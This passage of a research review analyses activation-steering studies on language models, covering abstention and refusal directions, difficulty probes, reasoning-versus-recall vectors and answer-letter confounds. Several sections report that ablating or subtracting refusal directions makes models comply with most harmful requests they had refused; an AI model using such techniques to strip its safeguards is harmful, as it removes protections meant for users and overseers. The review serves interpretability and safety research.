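| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel [name]? | *Pride and Prejudice* | *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist |
| Harm | Write a tutorial on how to [action] [object]. | "draft a weekly meal plan" | "pick a lock on a front door" |

For each reason, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations at the last token from 64 pairs and scaled it to length one. They kept another 128 pairs per reason for testing. For comparison, they also computed directions from groups taken from unrelated datasets, such as harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca.

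At a dose of 16 in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, all three template directions changed abstention as expected. Subtracting each one made the model answer more of the questions it should have declined, and adding each one made it decline more of the questions it should have answered. The results were nearly the same whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. When it did, steering changed the reasoning as well as the reply. For example, asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unsteered model confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, the model described the question as ambiguous in its reasoning and asked which bill the user meant.

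The template directions had larger effects than the directions from unrelated datasets, but the test questions came from the same templates, which favours the template directions. Testing on questions from a third source would be fairer. The templates also control for topic less well for harm than for ambiguity. A tutorial on picking locks and one on planning meals differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, while the two *Casino Royale* questions differ by a single word.

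### Effects of one direction on another kind of question

Steering along the direction for one reason to abstain also changed abstention for other reasons. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each changed abstention on all three kinds of question. The ambiguity direction changed abstention on missing-knowledge questions but not on harmful requests.

For example, the unsteered model replied that it did not recall a Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and it named no actress. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, the model replied that Emily Lacey played her, but no such actress exists. When they subtracted the ambiguity direction, the model credited the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson with the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country.

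At the layers where each direction steered best, the cosine similarity was 0.16 between the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Adding a unit vector with dose α changes the projection score along another direction by α times their cosine. If the directions came from the same layer, a dose of 16 along the ambiguity direction would raise the harm score by only about 1.5, and the same dose along the harm direction would raise the ambiguity score by the same amount.

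The effects may be asymmetric because some questions lie closer than others to the point where the model changes its reply. Cosine similarity can't explain the asymmetry, because it is symmetric. Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request without steering, and the harmful and harmless groups were further apart than the groups for ambiguity or missing knowledge. A small shift may therefore not have been enough to move any harmful request past the point where the reply changes. This makes the asymmetry weak evidence that harm or missing knowledge is more central than ambiguity.

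Some of the overlap may also come from how the questions were labelled. "Who is the editor of the *Canberra Times*?" was labelled ambiguous because it doesn't specify a date. The unsteered model declined to answer because it had no current data. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, the model made up an editor. They count this as an effect on an ambiguous question, but the model had originally declined because of missing knowledge.

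### Why the reported cosines differ

A cosine of 0.16 is well above chance for random directions, but Luo and colleagues' random mixtures of the main directions easily reached a cosine of 0.3 with a steering vector. Two contrast sets that share some differences in topic or format would give similar directions even if the reasons for abstaining were unrelated.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, measured how large this contribution can be. They computed a direction for impossible problems in mathematics and code, such as dividing by zero, and compared it with a refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts. Across 11 models, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.24. About 81% of this overlap came from the 100 directions along which the answerable problems varied most, which reflect topic, format and syntax. When they removed those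 100 directions before computing the impossibility direction, the cosine fell to 0.09.

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, also found little overlap, this time between missing knowledge and harm in Llama 3.1 8B. Lim and colleagues found more overlap when they combined directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reported the strongest overlap.

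| Study | Questions compared with harmful requests | Models | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |
| Du and Hu | Impossible mathematics and code | 11 models | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about invented names | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems, false premises | Three models | 0.25 to 0.68 |
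| Son and colleagues | Requests about things that do not exist | Six models | 0.70 to 0.79 |

The choice of model can't explain the whole range of cosines. Lim and colleagues' models included Llama 3.1 8B, and their lowest cosine was higher than the highest Aaliyan found in any layer of that model.

Son and colleagues' choice of prompts helps explain the high values. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic, such as ways to find someone's phone number. One prompt concerned a person or thing that does not exist, another asked for something sensitive, and each had a similar version that the model could answer. They kept a set only if all six models declined the first two prompts and answered the other two. Their directions therefore separate declined prompts from answered ones, as well as separating the reasons for declining. They also took the hidden states at the last token of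 the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal is represented more strongly than harmfulness. Itai and colleagues did not select their pairs by the model's behaviour, so their directions probably depend less on whether the model is about to refuse.

The topics may also have increased the overlap, because Son and colleagues chose areas where models often refuse to answer, including personal data, fraud and cyberattacks. A model asked for an invented person's phone number may decline because it has no such number, because phone numbers are private, or both.

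This might also explain why their probe trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86% of the missing-knowledge prompts correctly, while the one trained on missing knowledge classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly. If the missing-knowledge prompts also raise safety concerns, a safety probe will work on them, but a missing-knowledge probe can rely on invented names, which the safety prompts don't contain.

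Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why in its last layers. In the final layer of their fine-tuned Llama model, the shared part of the two directions raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". These results are consistent with the last layers choosing the wording of a refusal, but they do not show that the model identifies the reason only after committing to refuse. Something about the question has to trigger the refusal, and Ferrando and colleagues could detect unknown names in the middle layers, before the model had processed the rest of the prompt.

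### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of reasons for refusing. It used 11 contrast sets, which included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. Each set had at least 32 prompts to decline and an equal number of harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

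These cosines are less informative than they seem, because all but one of the contrast sets used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average hidden states for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.5. The typical values could therefore arise even if the different kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

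Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model declined exactly half of those it should decline and half of those it should answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model declined after steering along four of the directions. The first number in each cell is for prompts the model should decline, and the second is for prompts it should answer.

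| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| No determinate answer | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control for refusal and differ mainly in the style of the reply. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human. But the refusal rates had nearly reached their maximum, and any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything will give the same rates. The direction for incomplete requests is also an exception, since it had only a modest effect on the rates in Llama and barely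 changed them in Qwen.

Ablation avoids the problem of the maximum because it adds no vector. In Gemma, ablating the most effective of the 11 directions made the model stop refusing 14% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal raised this to 81%. The figures were 39% and 70% in Llama, and 74% and 87% in Qwen. Mixing many kinds of refusal reduces the contribution of each topic and leaves what they have in common, so the large effect of the mixed direction, especially in Gemma, is good evidence that ordinary refusals depend on a shared component.

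### One decision with several causes

The results fit an arrangement in which separate signals for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm feed a common decision to decline. Suppose a hidden state has scores q, k and h along three perpendicular directions for these attributes, and later layers make the model decline when

q + k + h > 5

A harmful request with scores (0, 0, 6) and a question about an invented name with scores (0, 6, 0) both lead the model to decline. Subtracting 2 from h lowers both totals to 4, so the model complies with the harmful request and also answers the question about the invented name, even though k has not changed. The three directions are orthogonal, yet steering along one changes the model's response to a question that scores only on another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* states this more generally in its abstract: "orthogonality alone does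 not imply independence under intervention".

Ablation has a different effect in this example because it sets h to 0. The model then complies with the harmful request but still abstains on the invented name, for which h was already 0. Aaliyan found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the safety direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while abstention for missing knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, ablating the direction for missing knowledge had only a weak effect, so missing knowledge may affect the decision through more than one direction.

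Ambiguity and missing knowledge may share part of their cause, since in both cases the model can't identify a single right answer. Itai and colleagues found that the directions for these two attributes become more similar in deeper layers, while those for ambiguity and harm become less similar. In Lim and colleagues' study, the directions for missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.57. Part of this similarity could come from the format of the datasets.

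Another possibility is that strong steering changes how compliant a model is, whatever its reason for declining. Lim and colleagues found evidence for and against this. They computed an abstention direction without using any harmful prompts, then subtracted it while three models processed 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but with steering they complied with 72 to 100% of them. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction. On unanswerable questions, however, random vectors also reduced abstention, from 100% to between 58 and 82% in the five models tested. The abstention direction reduced it to between 7 and 22%.

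Lim and colleagues also removed the part of the abstention direction that lay along the refusal direction and rescaled the remainder to the abstention direction's original length. This weakened the effect on harmful requests in Qwen and Gemma, so overlap between the two directions explains part of the effect in those models. In Llama, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell only from 88% to 87%. The remaining vector may still affect the decision to refuse through later layers, as in the example with three scores. It may also act on a broader tendency to withhold answers, since adding the original direction made the models abstain on ordinary conversational prompts too.

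The wording of the replies shows that the directions still carry different content. At the same layer and dose, 87 to 96% of valid replies under the abstention direction cited missing information, uncertainty or a false premise, while 96 to 100% of those under the refusal direction cited safety. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama answered under the abstention direction that there was no record of such a person, and under the refusal direction that it couldn't provide information on that.

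## Question difficulty and the kind of thinking a question needs

Difficulty affects whether a model's answer is right, whereas ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm affect whether it answers at all. Steering along a direction for difficulty might therefore improve the model's answers. But difficulty can mean how hard people find a question or how often a particular model gets it wrong, and these don't always match.

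### Difficulty for people and for a model

Researchers usually estimate difficulty for people from exam results, using item response theory. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the same function as in a logistic probe. A student with ability 1 solves a question of difficulty 0 with probability 0.73 and one of difficulty 3 with probability 0.12. Estimating abilities and difficulties together corrects for who took the exam. If half of a very strong class fails one question and half of an average class fails another, the first question gets the higher difficulty.

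The natural measure of a question's difficulty for a single model is the model's success rate, the share of K sampled answers that are right. If a model solves a question half the time, the standard error of this rate is 0.22 with five attempts and 0.07 with fifty. Turning the rate into a yes-or-no label adds noise. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) called a question easy if the model got it right three times out of three, so a question that the model solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of counting as easy.

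Item response theory also works with models in place of students. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, fitted a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models. Difficulty for the models only partly matched difficulty for people. The fitted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human-based ratings of the same programming problems, and of 0.42 with the official difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems.

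### Probes on 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also fitted a power law to see how the probes improve with model size:

1 − ρ = C·N^(−α)

Here ρ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, N is the number of parameters, and C and α are constants.

| Problems | Source of the ratings | Best ρ | Range across models | α |
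|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Students' results | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.045 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Contestants' results | 0.81 | 0.52 to 0.81 | 0.066 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Language models' results | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.58 | 0.020 |

With these exponents, increasing model size tenfold closes 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation on AMC, 14% on Codeforces and 5% on GSM8K. Size matters little on AMC, where a model with half a billion parameters reaches a correlation of 0.82. Much of what makes a competition problem hard for students must therefore be fairly easy to compute from its text.

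Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. But they compare human ratings of AMC problems with model-based ratings of GSM8K problems, so the difference could come from the problems as well as the ratings. If the GSM8K problems are more alike in difficulty than the AMC problems, they are harder to rank, whoever rated them. The GSM8K ratings also come from other models on a public leaderboard, and the model under study may find different problems hard.

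### Difficulty signals during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the better ones. They trained new probes at each step. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, particularly in the middle layers, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half of their performance in early and middle layers.

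They then removed the linear trend over training from both probe performance and MATH500 accuracy. The residuals were positively related for AMC (p < 0.001) and negatively related for GSM8K (p = 0.022). They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable signal for human difficulty and overwrites a noisy one derived from models.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes mainly from one training run, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so the p-values make it look stronger than it is. Subtracting a linear trend also doesn't remove a shared curve. If accuracy and probe performance both rise quickly and then level off, they will still correlate after the subtraction, even if neither affects the other. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether the pattern is reliable.

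### Steering towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, using the weights of an AMC probe as the direction and coefficients from −3 to 3. Negative coefficients, which steer towards easy problems, raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most of all at −3. They also shortened the output and made the model write more Python code. Positive coefficients mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems and lengthened the output, although a coefficient of 1 raised accuracy on hard ones.

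The paper interprets this result to mean that the model reasons better when it represents a problem as easier. Its main example suggests another explanation. The model is told that a list of positive numbers adds up to 96, their squares to 144 and their cubes to 216, and has to find how many numbers there can be. With steering at −3, it described a solution using Python and gave the right answer, 64. Without steering, and also at +3, it repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit.

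A reply that loops is wrong and runs to the token limit, so any intervention that stops loops will raise accuracy and shorten the output. Suppose one reply in ten loops up to a limit of 3,000 tokens and the others average 600. Stopping the loops would reduce the average from 840 to about 600 tokens and could add up to ten percentage points of accuracy, without any change in how the model represents difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell attribute the gain to less "hallucination", by which they mean failures such as looping. The extra code may also contribute, since writing a calculation as a program may help a model trained on mathematics and code.

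Steering in both directions was a useful check, but a vector that affects looping could also have opposite effects when its sign is reversed. Lugoloobi and Russell do not report a comparison with a random direction of equal length or a count of looping replies, and they note that the effect may be specific to this model. The simplest test would be to steer only on problems where the unsteered model finished its reply. If steering towards "easy" still raised accuracy on those problems, stopping loops could not be the whole explanation.

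A random direction is an important control because apparent gains in accuracy often disappear on new questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers correct, including a probe's weights and a difference in means. None consistently changed success on held-out questions. One method, an adapter trained by reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

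### Difficulty steering in reasoning models

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) ran a steering test they had specified in advance. They measured difficulty by how long Qwen3.5-4B reasoned about a problem, and trained probes on 497 olympiad-style problems to predict this length. On 60 problems, they then shifted the layer 15 hidden state at every prompt token by two standard deviations along the probe's direction.

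Probes in later layers predicted about 20% more reasoning after a shift towards "hard" and 17% less after a shift towards "easy". If these predictions had held, the length of the model's reasoning would have differed by 30 to 45% between the two conditions. It differed by 0.1% (95% confidence interval −9% to 12%). Accuracy was 93 to 96% throughout. The result fits the view that Lugoloobi and Russell's gains came from stopping loops, because this model usually finished its replies and had few errors left to fix.

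This test is not conclusive, because Ishraq and colleagues tried only one layer and one size of shift. The shift may also have been small, because they based its size on the standard deviation of hidden states averaged over the whole prompt, which probably vary less than those of single tokens. Their probes also needed 20 to 50 dimensions to read difficulty well, so a single direction may miss much of what the model uses.

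Gjølbye and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along a difficulty direction while it reasoned about programming problems, at strengths from −3 to 3 standard deviations. The average reasoning length stayed within 5%, and a random direction and a perpendicular one gave similar results. But before fitting the difficulty direction, they had removed the linear effect of reasoning length from both the hidden states and the difficulty ratings, so there was little reason to expect steering to change length. They measured length and the shape of the path that the hidden states take, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy changed.

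*How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a probe to predict how many tokens remain in a reply, then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's weights on the GSM8K test set. Steering at layer 24 produced average reply lengths from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The experiment did not measure accuracy, but it shows that a vector can shorten replies without being a direction for difficulty. Shorter output is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a problem as easier.

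### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed the main weakness of the comparison between AMC and GSM8K by measuring each model's own success rate on the AMC problems, which already had human ratings. They sampled 50 answers per problem from the Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They chose the layer, token and penalty on validation data and scored the probes on 2,975 other problems.

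The table gives rank correlations. The word baseline is a linear model on weighted word counts (TF-IDF), and the length baseline uses only the number of words in the problem.

| Predicted from the problem | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
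| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success: words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Probes on the hidden states predict human difficulty better than they predict the model's own success, even on the same problems. Word counts explain much of the difference. They predict human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74 on their own, and the hidden states add 0.09 to 0.15. The hidden states add more, 0.15 to 0.19, when predicting the model's success.

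At higher reasoning settings, GPT-OSS-20B solved more problems, but the rank correlation for the probe of its success fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Part of this fall comes from the measure, because a full ranking cannot match outcomes that contain ties. GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was wrong on 40% of AMC problems at the low setting and 16% at the high setting. If a model always failed those shares of problems and always solved the rest, a probe that ranked every failure as harder than every success would have a rank correlation of 0.85 at the low setting and 0.63 at the high setting.

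AUROC does not have this ceiling. On AMC it also fell, from 0.79 to 0.69, when the probe predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right, so the ceiling does not explain all of the decline. On MATH, however, AUROC was 0.85 at the low setting and 0.86 at the high one.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that the average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, fell from 0.78 to 0.64. At the high setting, the model got only two of the AIME problems wrong, so the AUROC for AIME depends on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The same two problems explain why a small neural network, which averaged 0.76 at the high setting, appeared to do better than the linear probe. On MATH and GSM8K alone, the network averaged 0.72, worse than the linear probe.

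Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model became less closely related as the model reasoned more. The correlation between human difficulty and the probe's predictions of the model's success was about 0.65 in absolute value at the low reasoning setting and about 0.45 at the high one. At every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. The length of the model's reasoning, however, followed human difficulty. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, which may be because those problems take more steps. A long chain of reasoning is therefore a poor sign that the model will fail.

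### Choosing a model for each question

Probes for success can help decide which model should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one for each of five options: two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings. For each question, their router picks the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. If a cheap model has p = 0.85 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.92 and c = 1, the router picks the cheap one at λ = 0.2, because 0.83 is higher than 0.72.

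On MATH, the router reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, about 70% less than the $40.00 cost of always using the high setting, which gave 92.0%. But always using the medium setting gave 91.4% for $11.78, so a similar saving was possible without a probe. On GSM8K, the router matched the 94.5% accuracy of the Qwen mathematics model but cost slightly more. A perfect router would have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44, so better probes could improve the router a lot.

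These probes transfer between kinds of mathematics better than the TriviaQA direction for correct answers did. In six of the seven configurations tested, a probe trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K.

Zhu and colleagues took one answer from a model when they predicted that a question was easy, and several from the same model when they predicted that it was hard. To make this prediction, they trained a two-layer neural network to estimate the quality of the eventual answer from last-layer hidden states. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the network separated easy from hard questions with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 on three benchmarks that include images, while asking the model to judge the difficulty gave 0.50 to 0.52. The network is non-linear, so it does not provide a single direction for steering.

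### Reasoning and recall

Questions also differ in the kind of thinking they need. "What is the capital of the USA?" requires recalling a fact, while "What is (5 + 2) × 3?" requires a calculation. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) computed the difference in mean activations at the last token between the two kinds of question. GPT-4o scored how much reasoning each question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, needs on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions above 0.5 counted as reasoning and the rest as recall. The questions' projections onto this direction had rank correlations with GPT-4o's scores of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

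The instructions for GPT-4o make it unclear what the direction represents. GPT-4o was told to add 0.5 for numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions. One example in the instructions was a legal question described as needing several steps of reasoning, but it scored 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities. A direction for numbers and calculation would therefore fit these labels well. Three of the authors rated 100 questions and agreed closely with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions. A better contrast set would include logic puzzles without numbers and questions answered by recalling a date or constant.

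Hong and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction at every token of the question, in one layer. They steered reasoning questions further towards reasoning and recall questions further towards recall, and used validation data to choose the multiple. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering.

| Questions | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
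|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, recall | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA (facts) | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval (humanities, in Chinese) | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
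| MGSM (GSM8K in other languages) | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and never fell. In a further experiment, accuracy on GSM8K rose as the dose increased from zero, while accuracy on the recall questions rose as the dose became more negative. This is good evidence that the sign of the vector matters. The largest gains were mostly on MMLU-Pro, which also supplied questions for computing the direction.

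It is less clear that the vector switches the model from recall to reasoning. In the experiment with varying doses, the shift was at most 15% of the distance between the two group means, which would leave most questions on the side where they started. The models could generate only 200 tokens, so a vector that made them reach an answer sooner would raise accuracy without improving their reasoning. Hong and colleagues report no results for a random direction with its dose tuned in the same way, so the table does not show how much of the gain is specific to this direction.

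They also collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and whose projection scores did not match GPT-4o's labels. Steering towards the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Because they had kept only questions the model got wrong, almost any intervention that changed the answers would have produced some correct ones. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guesses would be right about 10% of the time.

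### Bloom's taxonomy and circular measurement

Teachers often classify questions with Bloom's taxonomy, which has six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained logistic probes to predict a question's level from the last token's hidden state. They used 188 questions per level from two educational datasets and tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

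The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing, 73% for weighted word counts and 62% for sentence embeddings. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, such as Analyze and Evaluate, but the probes also confused Apply with Create, perhaps because both often use direct instructions. The high accuracy of word counts is unsurprising, since "define" suggests Remember and "design" suggests Create. The probes clearly detect more than word counts do, but this could include word order and phrasing as well as the kind of thinking required. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy reached 90% by layer 2, which is early for a model to have computed what kind of thinking a question needs.

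To test for a causal effect, Raimondi and Gabbrielli computed a vector v from the average hidden state for a question's own level to the average for Create. When they added αv to the hidden state in one model, the level the probe predicted rose by 1 to 1.5 on average, and it rose further with larger α.

This measurement is largely circular. Let w_C and w_L be the probe's weights for Create and for the original level. Adding αv changes the probe's preference for Create over that level by

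α(w_C − w_L)·v

Because v is the difference between the two group averages, (w_C − w_L)·v is how much larger the probe's Create score is, relative to its score for the original level, on the average Create question than on the average question of the original level. It is positive for any probe that can tell the two groups apart. In the layer where the researchers add v, the increase therefore follows from how they built v and the probe, before the model generates any text. In later layers the increase is not guaranteed, but the residual stream carries v forward, so a probe there will usually detect it too.

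Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that a shift in the probe's prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a causal effect on answers. They argue that no available classifier can reliably assign Bloom levels to generated text, so they compared sample outputs. In one example of steering at an early layer, the unsteered model continued a prompt about graphs with a question about how a histogram differs from a bar graph, while the steered model produced a question about how to interpret the data. With steering at layer 20, the text degenerated into repeated words such as "also also the graph graph", but the probe still predicted a higher level.

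In a better test, people would rate the replies without knowing which ones came from steering, and the set would include replies produced with random vectors of the same length. Ishraq and colleagues compared their probe's predictions with a direct measure of behaviour, the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. The predictions changed but the number of tokens did not.

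## What a successful steering result shows

In several of the experiments above, the steering vector changed the answers, and random vectors of the same length had much less effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the usual conclusion that if moving activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, the corresponding representation probably influences that behaviour. But this assumes that the researcher knows what the vector represents. A vector computed from answerable and unanswerable questions may also promote the word that opens an abstention, and a vector that improves a benchmark score may do so by changing something else that the score depends on. Three studies from 2026 examined what successful steering vectors had changed.

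### Reassigning the answer letters

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses NormBank, a dataset of social norms. Each prompt describes a behaviour in a setting, and the model has to classify the behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. When the researchers computed their directions, the letter A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

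The vector for steering from taboo to expected is the mean hidden state for expected cases minus the mean for taboo ones. Both means are taken at the last token of the prompt, after the list of options and the word "Answer:". At this token, a model that classifies correctly is about to output C for expected cases and A for taboo ones, so the difference in means can reflect the letters as well as the meanings. If adding the vector makes C more likely than A, the cause could be either the letters or the meanings.

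To separate the two, Gao and colleagues kept the vector, layer and dose fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. Suppose A now stands for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". A vector that makes the behaviour seem expected should raise A relative to B, while a vector that promotes the letter C over A will push the model towards "normal".

The table shows results averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three directions (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected), with the effects of random vectors subtracted. Each number is a change in the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities, so 4.63 means the ratio grew roughly a hundredfold.

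| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original key) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every new key, the vector shifted the model's answers more towards the original letter than towards the intended meaning. A study that used only the original key could have reported the whole effect of 4.63 as control over the model's judgement.

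In these prompts, A was always in the top row and C in the bottom one, so the vector might have favoured a row instead of a letter. To test this, Gao and colleagues combined the six keys with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for a total of 108 conditions. They treated C, Z and 3 as equivalent. They excluded some combinations in which a model misread the key, but otherwise each meaning appeared equally often with each symbol. A vector that only promoted symbols would therefore have an average effect on meaning of about zero.

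| Model | Original symbol | Intended meaning | Original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.55 | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The vectors thus affected both symbols and meanings, with the larger effect on meanings in Qwen and on symbols in the other three models. The effect on symbols was mostly specific to the letters A/B/C. In Mistral, it was 4.68 with those letters, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits.

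Some other tests also favoured meaning. On MNLI, where the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, the results for Qwen favoured meaning under all five new keys, while those for the other three models favoured letters. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate actions as bad, ok or good, the average over the four models favoured meaning under all five. The difference between datasets could be due to the choice of layer as well as the task. For Social Chemistry 101, Gao and colleagues steered three of the models near the middle of the network, while for the other two datasets they steered all four about three quarters of the way through.

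Depth also mattered on NormBank. When the researchers gave the vectors equal length at every layer, meaning had a larger effect than letters halfway through the network, but a smaller one from 62.5% of the way through onwards. The gap was widest at 75%. These results support the practice of excluding late layers when choosing a steering direction, and suggest that even a layer three quarters of the way through can be too late.

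Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the steering vector that promotes letters. They computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' logits, and found 4 to 16 dimensions per model that captured over 90% of these gradients' squared length. The part of the steering vector in these dimensions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on letters, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0% of the effect.

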